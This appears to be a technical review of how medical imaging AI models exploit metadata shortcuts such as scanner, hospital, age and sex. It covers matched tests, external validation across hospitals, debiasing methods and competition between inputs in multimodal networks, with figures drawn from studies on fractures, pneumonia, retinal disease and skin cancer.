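With full matching, the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Every test set contains the same fractures, and the model flagged about three quarters of them each time. But it wrongly flagged 23% of healthy patients chosen at random and 63% of those chosen because their records resembled a fracture patient's.

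Matching on age and sex alone hardly changed the AUC, so that test would not have revealed a problem with this model. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers also matched on body mass index, pain and falls. Matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners, probably because hospitals route patients who have fallen differently from patients with a chronic ache. Some of the apparent effect of patient data may therefore be an effect of the scanner, and the drop doesn't show that the network had recognised pain in an X-ray.

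The 0.52 applies to this model and is weak evidence about hip X-rays in general, since radiologists find most fractures on them. The model was unlikely to detect a thin fracture line because it shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and then reduced it to ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. The training set also had only 572 X-rays with fractures.

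### A doctor who counts the same evidence twice

A model that detects risk factors in an X-ray could still be useful, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age and that she fell may count those factors twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this doctor with a Naive Bayes model, which multiplies the odds from each piece of evidence as if the pieces were independent.

Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture, and that a patient's age and fall multiply her odds of having one by four. Her risk is then 11%. If the image score reflects only her age and fall, a doctor who multiplies the odds by four again because of the score counts the same information twice and estimates her risk at 33%.

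In the study, the loss from double counting was small. Combining the image score with patient data in this way gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for patient data alone. With process data added, the AUCs were 0.90, 0.91 and 0.87 respectively. The imitation doctor therefore still gained from the image model. But AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it does not measure errors in the risks themselves, such as a risk of 11% becoming 33%. A calibration analysis, which compares predicted risks with actual rates, would show more of the harm.

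### The hip fracture model from Adelaide

The same test had a very different result on another hip fracture model. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 on 3,354 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 348 of them with fractures. Badgeley and colleagues found an AUC of 0.99 on its test cases with both random and fully matched controls (p = 0.14).

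The Adelaide records had fewer fields to match on, so an unrecorded variable could in principle have helped the model. But the two groups would have to differ on that variable by about 3.5 standard deviations, a very large gap, to reach 0.994 by the age formula. All the test patients came from the emergency department, so the model could not gain by recognising the department. A separate network had also removed images with metal from earlier hip operations, an obvious clue to a past fracture. The simplest explanation for the result is that the model recognises broken hips.

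Several design differences could explain this. Gale and colleagues trained one network to find the neck of the femur, where these fractures occur, and cropped the X-ray to that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They took labels from surgical records as well as radiology reports, and a radiologist then reviewed the cases where a trained model disagreed with the label. This raised the accuracy of the labels from about 95% to over 99.9%. Based on their published rates, the training set had roughly 2,700 fractured hips, nearly five times as many as in New York.

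Nobody has changed these one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Image resolution is probably not the full explanation, because pretrained networks that needed smaller images scored only 0.035 lower on Adelaide's validation data. The cropping may matter more, because it keeps detail around the fracture and removes the edges of the X-ray, where markers and traces of the scanner often appear.

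### Matched tests of retinal and chest X-ray models

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) applied matching to foundation models, large networks pretrained on many images and then adapted to particular diagnoses. In ODIR-5K, a collection of 6,713 retinal photographs, cataract is strongly related to age, and a model given only age and sex had an AUC of 0.725. Sharma matched each of the 307 eyes with cataract to one without it from a patient within two years of the same age. On these pairs, the age-and-sex model's AUC fell to 0.473, close to chance, while the three image models scored between 0.955 and 0.961, compared with about 0.97 on the full data. The image models' performance barely depended on age, presumably because a clouded lens visibly blurs the photograph.

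Results were less reassuring for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. In PAPILA, a collection of 420 eyes, the healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma. A model called RETFound, with its pretrained features frozen, had an AUC of 0.826 on all the eyes and about 0.78 on 79 age-matched pairs. Sharma then fine-tuned the model by training part of the network further on the PAPILA photographs. The AUC on all the eyes stayed between 0.827 and 0.837 in three runs, but the AUC on the matched pairs dropped to between 0.72 and 0.74.

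Fine-tuning made the model depend more on age without changing the score that most papers report. Among healthy eyes, it raised the correlation between the glaucoma score and age from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On ODIR-5K, which is larger and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma, fine-tuning raised the AUC for glaucoma from 0.83 to 0.91, and the AUC was still about 0.90 on matched pairs. The comparison doesn't show whether the larger size or the weaker link kept it high there.

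Sharma also removed information about age and sex from the features of six models and retrained the disease classifiers. The AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease. The classifiers may have used age and sex as clues, or ageing and the disease may change the same parts of the image. If the first explanation is right, the loss should disappear on age-matched pairs, whereas some should remain if the second is right. A small loss remained in four combinations, one for glaucoma and three for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. It disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex, so the classifiers had been using sex. The test cannot reliably detect effects below 0.005 in AUC.

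Sharma attributes all these losses to shortcuts, but matching can't establish that. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and a classifier that had learned a true difference in risk would lose its advantage on matched pairs, just like one that had learned a difference created by how patients were recruited.

An image model that does well on a matched test may still fail on new data. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) compares mutant and normal animal skulls from several studies. On matched specimens, a metadata-only model performed exactly at chance, while an image network had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79. But when the researchers left one study out of the training data, the network's AUC on that study was no better than chance.

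### Groups, regression and retraining

Stratification is the simplest alternative to matching for holding metadata constant. Researchers split the patients by age or sex and report results within each group. Gerrits and colleagues did this for measurements that their networks predicted from retinal photographs. Before stratification, the testosterone predictions accounted for 54% of the variation between people (R² = 0.54), but men have much more testosterone than women, and the network could recognise sex.

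The researchers therefore trained new networks on women only and on men only, and the R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04. A network trained on a random half of the data still reached 0.48, so the smaller training sets did not cause the drop. The original network had in effect been predicting sex. For systolic blood pressure, however, the R² was 0.44 in women and 0.19 in men, compared with 0.29 for the random half, so the photographs contained information about blood pressure beyond the patient's sex.

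The choice of groups matters as much in stratification as the choice of fields does in matching. When Gerrits and colleagues split the test set by age, the R² for testosterone stayed between 0.45 and 0.61 because every age group still contained both sexes. Stratification keeps all the patients but cannot handle many fields at once. Splitting each of the 19 patient and process variables in the New York study in two would create 524,288 groups for 207 fractures.

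Regression handles several metadata fields better than matching does. Researchers fit a model to the metadata and the image model's score, then check whether the score still improves the prediction. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) did this for heart attacks in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, with electrocardiograms instead of images. Pretraining their best network to predict age and sex had increased its AUC for heart attacks from 0.793 to 0.851, which raised the suspicion that the network had merely learned to recognise older men.

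With age and sex as extra inputs, the AUC was 0.814 without pretraining and 0.853 with it. The advantage of pretraining shrank from 0.058 to 0.039, so about a third of the advantage seems to have come from age and sex and the rest from something else in the recordings. Nyström and colleagues also tested the brand, software version and location of the recording machines, which together gave an AUC of 0.495.

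A regression of this kind shows whether a model's score contains information beyond the metadata, but not whether it also contains the metadata, which a doctor needs to know to avoid counting the same information twice. The regression also assumes a particular shape for the effect of age, usually a steady rise. If that shape is wrong, the image score can appear useful only because it captures the effect of age better than the regression does.

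Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues used on chest X-rays and skin photographs, varies how much information about age the network itself encodes. They trained 125 networks for each task. In the original data on fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between a network's error in predicting age and how unequal its results were across ages was −0.22, a weak sign of a shortcut. The correlation was −0.67 when the age gap was exaggerated and not significant when the gap was removed.

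These experiments also show that finding age in a network's features is weak evidence that the network uses age as a shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates differed by an average of 47% per decade of age in those trained with the exaggerated age gap, compared with 1.6% in those trained without a gap. Removing the gap also left the mean AUC almost unchanged (0.883, against 0.882 originally), so these networks did not need the age difference to detect fluid. Shortcut testing requires retraining the model many times, which a hospital that has bought a finished product cannot do. It also detects a shortcut without measuring how much of the AUC depends on it.

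### Where matching falls short

Matching discards data. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matching men and women on age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, along with a filter for image quality, cut 9,944 photographs to 2,967. Small studies have too little data to lose this much. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), on detecting a lung disease from speech, found about 24 matched pairs among 67 people. With so few, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. The researchers drew 2,000 different matched sets to avoid depending on a lucky one, but redrawing from the same 67 people is no substitute for testing new patients. The choice of matched set can also change the result. In Sharma's results, a single set of PAPILA pairs put the fine-tuned model at 0.68 to 0.70, about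 0.03 below the average over 20 sets.

Groups can be equal in size without being matched. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025) used data for predicting stroke from retinal images that included 1,263 people with stroke (mean age 75.8) and 1,263 without (mean age 66.7). Age alone would have an AUC of about 0.69, according to the age formula adjusted for unequal spreads.

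Matching can still leave a difference between the groups. *MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for testing software that detects abnormalities in brain scans, matched slices with and without an abnormality by the area of brain shown. With a loose limit on how much the areas could differ, brain area alone still predicted abnormality with an AUC of 0.668. A stricter limit reduced the AUC to 0.560 but kept only 46% of the abnormal slices. When slices were also matched by position, 11.3% remained, and the AUCs of simple checks based on area or position rose above 0.91. Researchers should therefore run the metadata-only model on the matched set before interpreting the image model's score, as the speech study did with age and sex.

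A matched set also has a different mix of cases from a clinic. When the New York model flagged an X-ray in the full test set, there was a fracture 9% of the time. In the balanced set with random controls, the same model's figure was 76%, because half of the X-rays there had fractures. AUC doesn't depend on the share of fractures, but it does depend on which patients without fractures are included. Matched controls tend to be older and frailer, and worn or thin bones may be harder to tell from broken ones, so part of a drop in AUC after matching can come from the harder comparison. A good result after matching is therefore easier to interpret than a bad one. The Adelaide model, for example, kept its score against the harder controls too.

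Matching removes information that a tool estimating a patient's overall risk ought to use. Training a model to ignore age may also suppress diagnostically useful information, according to *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026). Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working without a doctor can benefit from patient and process data. A low AUC on a matched test set is a more serious fault in a tool meant to report only what the image shows than in a risk tool.

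Finally, a study can match only on variables that were recorded. Large public X-ray collections seldom include the scanner settings or the order priority, so a study using these collections can match on age and sex and still miss the kind of clue that the New York model depended on. Masking part of the image does not require such records. In Sourget and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, networks given images with the lungs masked still detected fluid much better than was possible from birth year, sex and projection view (an AUC of 0.72), so the images must have contained clues beyond those three fields.

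The same researchers masked retinal photographs from an Indian glaucoma collection. Networks given everything except the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease, had AUCs of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. Networks given only the disc reached 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for whole photographs, so the useful diagnostic information was evidently in the disc.

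## Tests at other hospitals and in shifted populations

Unlike matching, an external test can expose links that run through unrecorded variables. Another hospital has its own equipment, referrals and record-keeping, so links that arose from the first hospital's practices will probably be weaker, absent or even reversed there. If a model's score falls, part of the original score may have depended on links that don't hold at the new hospital. The fall doesn't show which links those are, because the scanners, patients and labelling all change at once.

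### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the first such tests in radiology. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

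A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the images in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set by hospital alone, without analyzing them, gave an AUC of 0.861.

The network did at least as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as in either hospital it had trained on. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The AUC of 0.931 was higher because that test set mixed patients from the two hospitals. In about 73% of the pairs that make up that AUC, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH. If the network scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and kept its separate AUCs within each hospital, its combined AUC would be 0.929, almost exactly the reported figure.

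A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It did so partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, although most other regions were enough on their own. A third network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The emergency department's machines stored their images with black and white inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

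Networks trained at one hospital could not use differences between hospitals to improve their scores, but they still did worse in two of four external tests. The NIH network's score fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's score fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital. The two drops could have several causes. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labeled cases from Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

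To isolate one cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The values in the hospital-only column come from the formula for yes/no fields.

| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
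| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the rates were unequal, its score on its own test set rose and its score in Indiana fell. Learning to recognise the hospital therefore seems to have made the networks worse at recognising pneumonia, as well as inflating their internal scores. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each AUC there is uncertain by about 0.09, but all four networks trained on unequal rates scored lower there than the one trained on equal rates.

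### Larger collections and newer models

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, repeated the comparison on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including heart recordings, lung sounds and discharge notes as well as images. The average AUC fell from 0.87 on the original source to 0.68 on an external one.

They also proposed a way to predict the drop without external data. They shuffle the pixels of every image at random, which destroys all shapes and keeps only the mix of light and dark, and train a new model on the result. They count whatever that model scores above 0.5 as shortcut learning and subtract it from the ordinary model's AUC. These are the results for images:

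| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC with shuffled pixels | Predicted external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (CheXpert), 0.76 (NIH) |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.76 (NIH) |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 (NIH) |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 (CheXpert) |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 (Toronto) |
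| Diagnostic lung CT, Toronto | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 (radiotherapy CT, Toronto) |

Losses varied widely around the average, with the CheXpert model losing 0.02 or 0.03 and the COVID-19 model losing 0.35. For CheXpert, the internal score predicted the external scores better than the pixel-shuffling estimate did, so the estimate is most useful where shortcuts are strong. Models trained on shuffled data averaged only 0.52 on shuffled external data, which supports the view that the mix of light and dark pixels mostly reflects local equipment and habits.

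Pooling two collections did not reliably help. Adding the NIH images to MIMIC-CXR lowered the AUC on CheXpert from 0.73 to 0.69, perhaps because the network learned to tell the sources apart. The CT result also shows that much can change within one hospital network. The external scans came from a different department with its own scanners and protocols, and the patients were scanned to plan radiotherapy for lung cancer rather than to check for lung scarring.

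Chest X-ray models in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) kept most of their ability to rank patients when tested on data from other hospitals. The average AUC of a network trained at NIH fell from 0.857 there to 0.824 on CheXpert. For the slightly different list of findings used with a Vietnamese collection, its AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893. Several radiologists had agreed on the Vietnamese labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports, and cleaner labels can raise the AUC even if the model is unchanged.

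The thresholds for calling an image positive transferred much less well. On CheXpert, the same network's sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8% for oedema and from 40.9% to 13.6% for an enlarged heart, even though its AUC was still above 0.82 for both. At that sensitivity, a hospital using the model with its original thresholds would miss almost every case of oedema, and a reader could not tell this from the AUCs alone.

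A good external score can mislead too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that some shortcuts exist both at the training hospital and elsewhere. For example, if two hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable X-rays will do well at both.

Scoring the model separately on external patients who resemble the training patients can help narrow down the cause of a drop in performance. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) did this with data from five hospitals that implant heart valves through a catheter, holding out one hospital at a time. Ordinary external validation showed a gap for four of the five. Prediction errors grew as patients became less like the training population, so part of the gap probably reflects a different mix of patients.

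### A liver model that ranked patients backwards

External testing can also expose plain mistakes. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, graded liver scarring from 460 MRI examinations made on three scanners. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage, made up 38% of the cases on one scanner, 61% on another and 52% on the third, a Siemens machine called B2. They tested a random forest using image-derived measurements such as liver shape and texture. Its AUC for cirrhosis on B2 patients was 0.726 when other B2 patients were in the training data, but 0.171 when B2 was held out.

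An AUC this far below chance means that the forest ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order, so something that predicted cirrhosis on the other scanners predicted its absence on B2. The team traced the problem to a processing error that had left the liver image empty in 115 of the 460 examinations. When the training data included B2, the forest had presumably learned what an empty image meant on that scanner. The team then deliberately introduced similar errors, which ordinary cross-validation barely detected.

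After correcting the error, they scored each model on how often it ranked two patients from the same scanner in the right order, so that recognising the scanner could not help. A neural network ranked 64.6% of pairs correctly on scanners it had not trained on, and the forest ranked about 56% correctly. The two had been indistinguishable when every scanner was represented in training, so the usual test would have given no reason to prefer the neural network.

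### Training sets that change one thing

Researchers can avoid mixing several causes by using one image collection and changing a single property of the training set. The results depend on whether they change how many patients from each group it contains or how strongly group membership predicts the disease.

Raumanns and colleagues used 35,884 skin lesions from the ISIC archive to build training sets that ranged from all men to all women, and tested every network on equal numbers of men and women. In each set, half of the men's lesions and half of the women's were malignant, so sex alone predicted malignancy with an AUC of exactly 0.50 and could not serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

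Networks trained only or mostly on men did clearly better on men. Training only or mostly on women had a weaker effect. A plain network trained on 95% women did equally well on both sexes, and did better on women only when its training set contained no men. Overall AUCs stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Changing the age mix mattered less, because the networks did best on patients up to 50 and worse on older ones regardless of the training set. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the features of a lesion in older skin.

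They also tested the networks on the smartphone photographs of PAD-UFES-20 and on an Italian collection of dermatoscope images. AUCs were considerably lower on both, especially on the smartphone photographs. In the Italian collection, the gaps between men and women mostly shrank. The change of camera and country evidently mattered more than the proportion of women in the training set.

*Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* ran a similar experiment within PAD-UFES-20, with training sets containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. It compared a neural network with logistic regression on ten image-derived measurements, such as asymmetry and colour. The proportion of women had no significant effect on either model. The network did better on men, with an average AUC of 0.758 compared with 0.716 for women, while logistic regression showed no significant difference (0.727 for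 men and 0.745 for women). Each test set had only 104 patients, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the training mix.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) varied the link between sex and disease instead. The researchers used photoacoustic imaging, which sends light into the body and records the sound that the tissue gives off, on the calves of 147 people to detect narrowed leg arteries. Each training set had 24 men and 24 women, and 24 of these 48 people had the disease. In the balanced set, half of each sex had the disease. In the most extreme set, every man had it and no woman did, so the disease and sex labels were identical.

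Networks trained on the extreme set lost 0.21 in AUC when the test set was balanced. Networks trained on the balanced set performed consistently regardless of how sex and disease were linked in the test set. The shortcut was available because a network could recognise sex from the images with an AUC of 0.75, nearly as well as it could recognise the disease (0.79). These figures are rough because the test pool had 40 people, but the pattern is the same as in the pneumonia experiment.

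Together, these studies suggest that differences in disease rates between men and women are a greater danger than differences in their numbers. A dataset with 80% men may be fairly safe if the disease is equally common in both sexes, but even a dataset with equal numbers can be badly misleading if most of the patients are men and most of the healthy people are women.

### How metadata-only models travel

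Published external tests of metadata-only models seem to be rare. Leming and Im tested one outside the training hospital in their dementia study. It scored lower than the image model, but that gap does not show how much its own score had dropped from the training hospital.

For some metadata fields, arithmetic can give the results of the missing tests. As in the two-hospital example, a model whose only input is the hospital has an AUC of 0.50 within any single hospital, so the ranking that gave an AUC of 0.861 on the NIH and Mount Sinai data would be useless in Indiana.

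Age can fail in a similar way if it is a proxy for the hospital. The average age in Zech and colleagues' data was 63.2 at Mount Sinai and 46.9 at NIH. If age had no relation to pneumonia within either hospital, patients with pneumonia in the combined data would still be older on average, because most of them came from Mount Sinai. A model using age alone would then have an AUC of about 0.68 on the combined data, but 0.50 in Indiana. Age can therefore look like a risk factor in combined data when it only indicates the hospital. Computing the age-only AUC separately for each hospital would reveal this without external data.

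Even where age reflects true risk, the AUC of an age-only model depends on the spread of ages, which differs greatly between the chest X-ray collections. People over 80 account for 22.6% of the images in the Spanish PadChest collection and 0.9% of the NIH images.

### Weakening a known link during training

If researchers know which correlation is unlikely to hold in a new population, they can train the model to depend on it less. The simplest method is to resample or reweight the training cases until the disease is equally common in each group. For example, using the balanced pneumonia set instead of the most unequal one raised the AUC in Indiana from 0.641 to 0.732 and lowered the internal AUC from 0.899 to 0.739. Much of the internal drop occurs because recognising the hospital no longer improves a network's score on the balanced test set, rather than because the network is worse at detecting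 pneumonia.

Worst-group training gives extra weight to whichever group the network currently performs worst on. Adversarial training adds a second output that is trained to predict the patient's group from the network's internal features, and adjusts the features to make that prediction fail.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* by training 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and testing them on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They mainly measured the gap in error rates between groups, which is a sign of shortcut learning but can have other causes. The share of enlarged hearts that ordinary networks missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Worst-group and adversarial training could close this gap on MIMIC-CXR while keeping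 AUC similar.

The improvement had drawbacks that AUC does not measure. When the task was to recognise a normal X-ray, the match between predicted risks and actual rates varied more across groups in networks with more equal error rates. These networks also scored worse on two measures that depend on the share of flags that are correct.

Equal error rates across patient groups did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Networks with higher AUCs on MIMIC-CXR tended to have higher AUCs elsewhere. But in five of 16 combinations of finding and patient group, networks with smaller error-rate gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relation was positive but weak. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR.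 Adversarial training produced the smallest gaps at other hospitals on average.

Other results for adversarial training are less encouraging. Raumanns and colleagues found that it reduced the difference between the sexes mainly when most of the training patients were women. In the liver study, Pritha and colleagues trained a network to hide which scanner had made the image, and it ranked patients on new scanners no better than the ordinary network. The scanner could be predicted from every set of features they tested, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998, and the sets that predicted it less well did not generalise better. The studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. Hiding a patient's group may help to equalise errors without improving how well the model ranks patients in a new hospital.

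These methods need a label for the shortcut on every training case, and for many shortcuts no such label exists. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) avoids this requirement with a "specialist teacher", a network trained on a small subset selected to be free of the shortcut. A second network, the student, then learns from the full, biased data, with a penalty that pushes its predictions towards the teacher's. The penalty applies at several intermediate layers as well as at the final output, because the effect of a shortcut often appears in the earlier layers.

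On chest X-rays, skin lesions and artificial brain scans, the student consistently did better than networks trained in the ordinary way or with reweighting methods. It often performed nearly as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut, even on external images. But the researchers had added the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what to keep out of the teacher's data. Someone using the method on real records would have to find a clean subset without being sure which shortcuts the other records contained.

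### When age or sex really matters

Like matching, all these methods may discard useful information. Yang and colleagues accept this objection and give the example of breast cancer, where sex affects the risk. They argue that a model's reliance on such a field should match the size of its true effect, not fall to zero.

A worked example in Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, helps to show what is at stake. Suppose patients are either old or young, and either diseased or healthy, and that the two are unrelated in the population. A study enrols patients so that 90% are either old and diseased or young and healthy. A scan measurement rises by two units with disease and by two units with age, with random noise that has a standard deviation of half a unit. At a second hospital the enrolment is reversed, and only 10% of the patients fit the first study's pattern. Zhu and colleagues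 give the error rates in the first and third rows, and the other two follow from the same assumptions:

| What the rule uses | Error, first hospital | Error, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 10% | 90% |
| Scan alone | 5% | 45% |
| Scan, corrected for age | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Scan, corrected for age, plus the first hospital's link between age and disease | 1.2% | 6.7% |

The second row shows why withholding age from a model may not protect it. The scan contains information about age, so a rule that uses only the scan cannot distinguish an old healthy patient from a young diseased one, and it fails badly when enrolment changes. Using age to interpret the scan removes the problem. The last two rows quantify the objection. Ignoring the link between age and disease nearly doubles the errors at the first hospital, from 1.2% to 2.3%, but reduces errors at the second by almost two thirds.

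Zhu and colleagues built a method that tries to make this correction without requiring the user to specify which variables to correct for. It needs at least three groups of patients enrolled in different ways, and its guarantees depend on the equipment staying the same. In exploratory tests on predicting deaths in intensive care, it raised the AUC by about 0.035 when the model moved between two American databases. That is much less than the gain in their simulations, where they knew exactly what had changed.

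If the link between age and disease is real and holds at the new hospital, the fourth rule is the best of the four for estimating a patient's risk. A hospital can check whether the link holds before it installs anything, because its own records contain the rate of disease at each age and the check requires no images.

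## How metadata changes what a multimodal model learns

In the last example, the rule that corrected a scan for age worked because Zhu and colleagues knew exactly how age affected the scan. A multimodal network has to learn such a rule from examples. The metadata it receives during training can change what its image branch, the part that processes the image, learns about the disease.

### One training step

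A simple multimodal classifier adds an image term a to a metadata term b and converts the sum into a probability of disease:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b)).

Let y be 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let p be the model's predicted probability of disease. Under the usual training loss, every weight in the image branch changes in proportion to the error, p − y. The branch has no other training signal, so anything that shrinks the error also weakens that signal.

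The image branch learns most from patients whom the metadata misclassify. In one example, a diseased patient's image has a feature with the value 1, the feature's weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. If the metadata term is 0, then p is 0.50, the error is −0.50 and the weight rises by 0.050. If the term is 2, then p is 0.88, the error is −0.12 and the weight rises by only 0.012. If the metadata wrongly suggest good health, with a term of −2, the weight rises by 0.088.

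How much training signal the image branch loses depends on how informative the metadata are. Suppose half the patients are diseased and a yes/no field matches the diagnosis for 88% of them. Once the network has learned to use the field, the average size of the error falls from 0.50 to 0.21. With a field that matches for 67%, roughly as informative as age in the Chinese mammography data, the error falls only to 0.44. Age and sex alone should therefore slow the image branch's learning very little, while a hospital code or a doctor's note could slow it a lot.

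A smaller error is not harmful in itself, because the image may still explain what the metadata cannot. It becomes harmful if training stops before the image branch has learned from the remaining error, or if the network memorises its training cases and the error vanishes.

The same formula also suggests a benefit of supplying age directly. When a logistic model has fitted age properly, its errors have no linear relation to age. Training then no longer pushes the model, on balance, to use image features that merely track age, such as wrinkled skin. This could encourage the image branch to detect the disease rather than infer age from pixels. However, the push disappears only after the network has fitted the age field, and any age information already encoded in a pretrained network is not erased.

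To find out which effect dominates, researchers could train the same network twice, once with patients' true ages and once with ages shuffled among patients. They could then freeze both image branches and test how well each predicts age, and how well each predicts disease among patients of similar age. If the network had learned less about disease from the images because it had the metadata, the branch trained with true ages would be worse at detecting disease. If the metadata had instead made it unnecessary to estimate age from the images, that branch would be worse at predicting age and at least as good at detecting disease. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

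### Greedy and competing inputs

Research on competition between inputs began outside medicine. *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019) reported that a network trained jointly on several inputs often did worse than the best network trained on one of them. In video recognition, for example, adding sound to the pictures could lower accuracy. The paper attributes this to different inputs overfitting at different speeds. Its remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each input its own loss and weights these losses by comparing how much the network overfits with how much it improves on new cases.

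In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (2022), Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from faster and then largely stops learning from the other. They tested a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, with a branch for each and links between the branches. After training, they replaced the signals each branch received from the other with their average. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth branch, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from the colour branch.

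The same year, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, analysed a small network that adds the outputs of two branches, much like the classifier above. Each input was enough to classify most cases but not all. They proved that joint training would teach the network to use only some of its inputs, even though it could learn either one alone. In their proof the two inputs are equally informative, and the random starting weights determine which one the network learns to use. In an experiment with pictures and descriptions of items, the image branch from joint training scored zero on some categories that an image-only network could partly recognise.

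These results apply only loosely to medical image models, because the proof assumes random starting weights and most of these models start from weights learned on other images. A pretrained image branch may already detect useful features while the metadata branch is still learning.

In *UniMod*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a large vision-language model to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs and clinical notes, after deleting terms that revealed the diagnosis. The AUC was 0.734 with photographs alone, 0.814 with notes alone and 0.716 with both, so adding the photographs to the notes made the model considerably worse.

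Gu and colleagues point out that the joint model's loss had fallen to 0.026 by the end of training, while the loss for predictions from its image features was still 0.774, worse than the 0.693 from always giving a probability of 50%. The image loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary joint training does not train the model to predict from the image alone. The very low joint loss and mediocre test AUC do suggest that the model had memorised much of its training set. The most direct evidence about the image branch comes from removing the notes, which left the joint model with an AUC of 0.627, well below the 0.734 of a model trained only on photographs.

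The researchers then added separate losses for the image and the text. The AUC rose to 0.850 with both inputs. Without the notes it was 0.736, almost exactly the image-only model's score. The extra losses seem to have restored the image branch's performance, which joint training had reduced.

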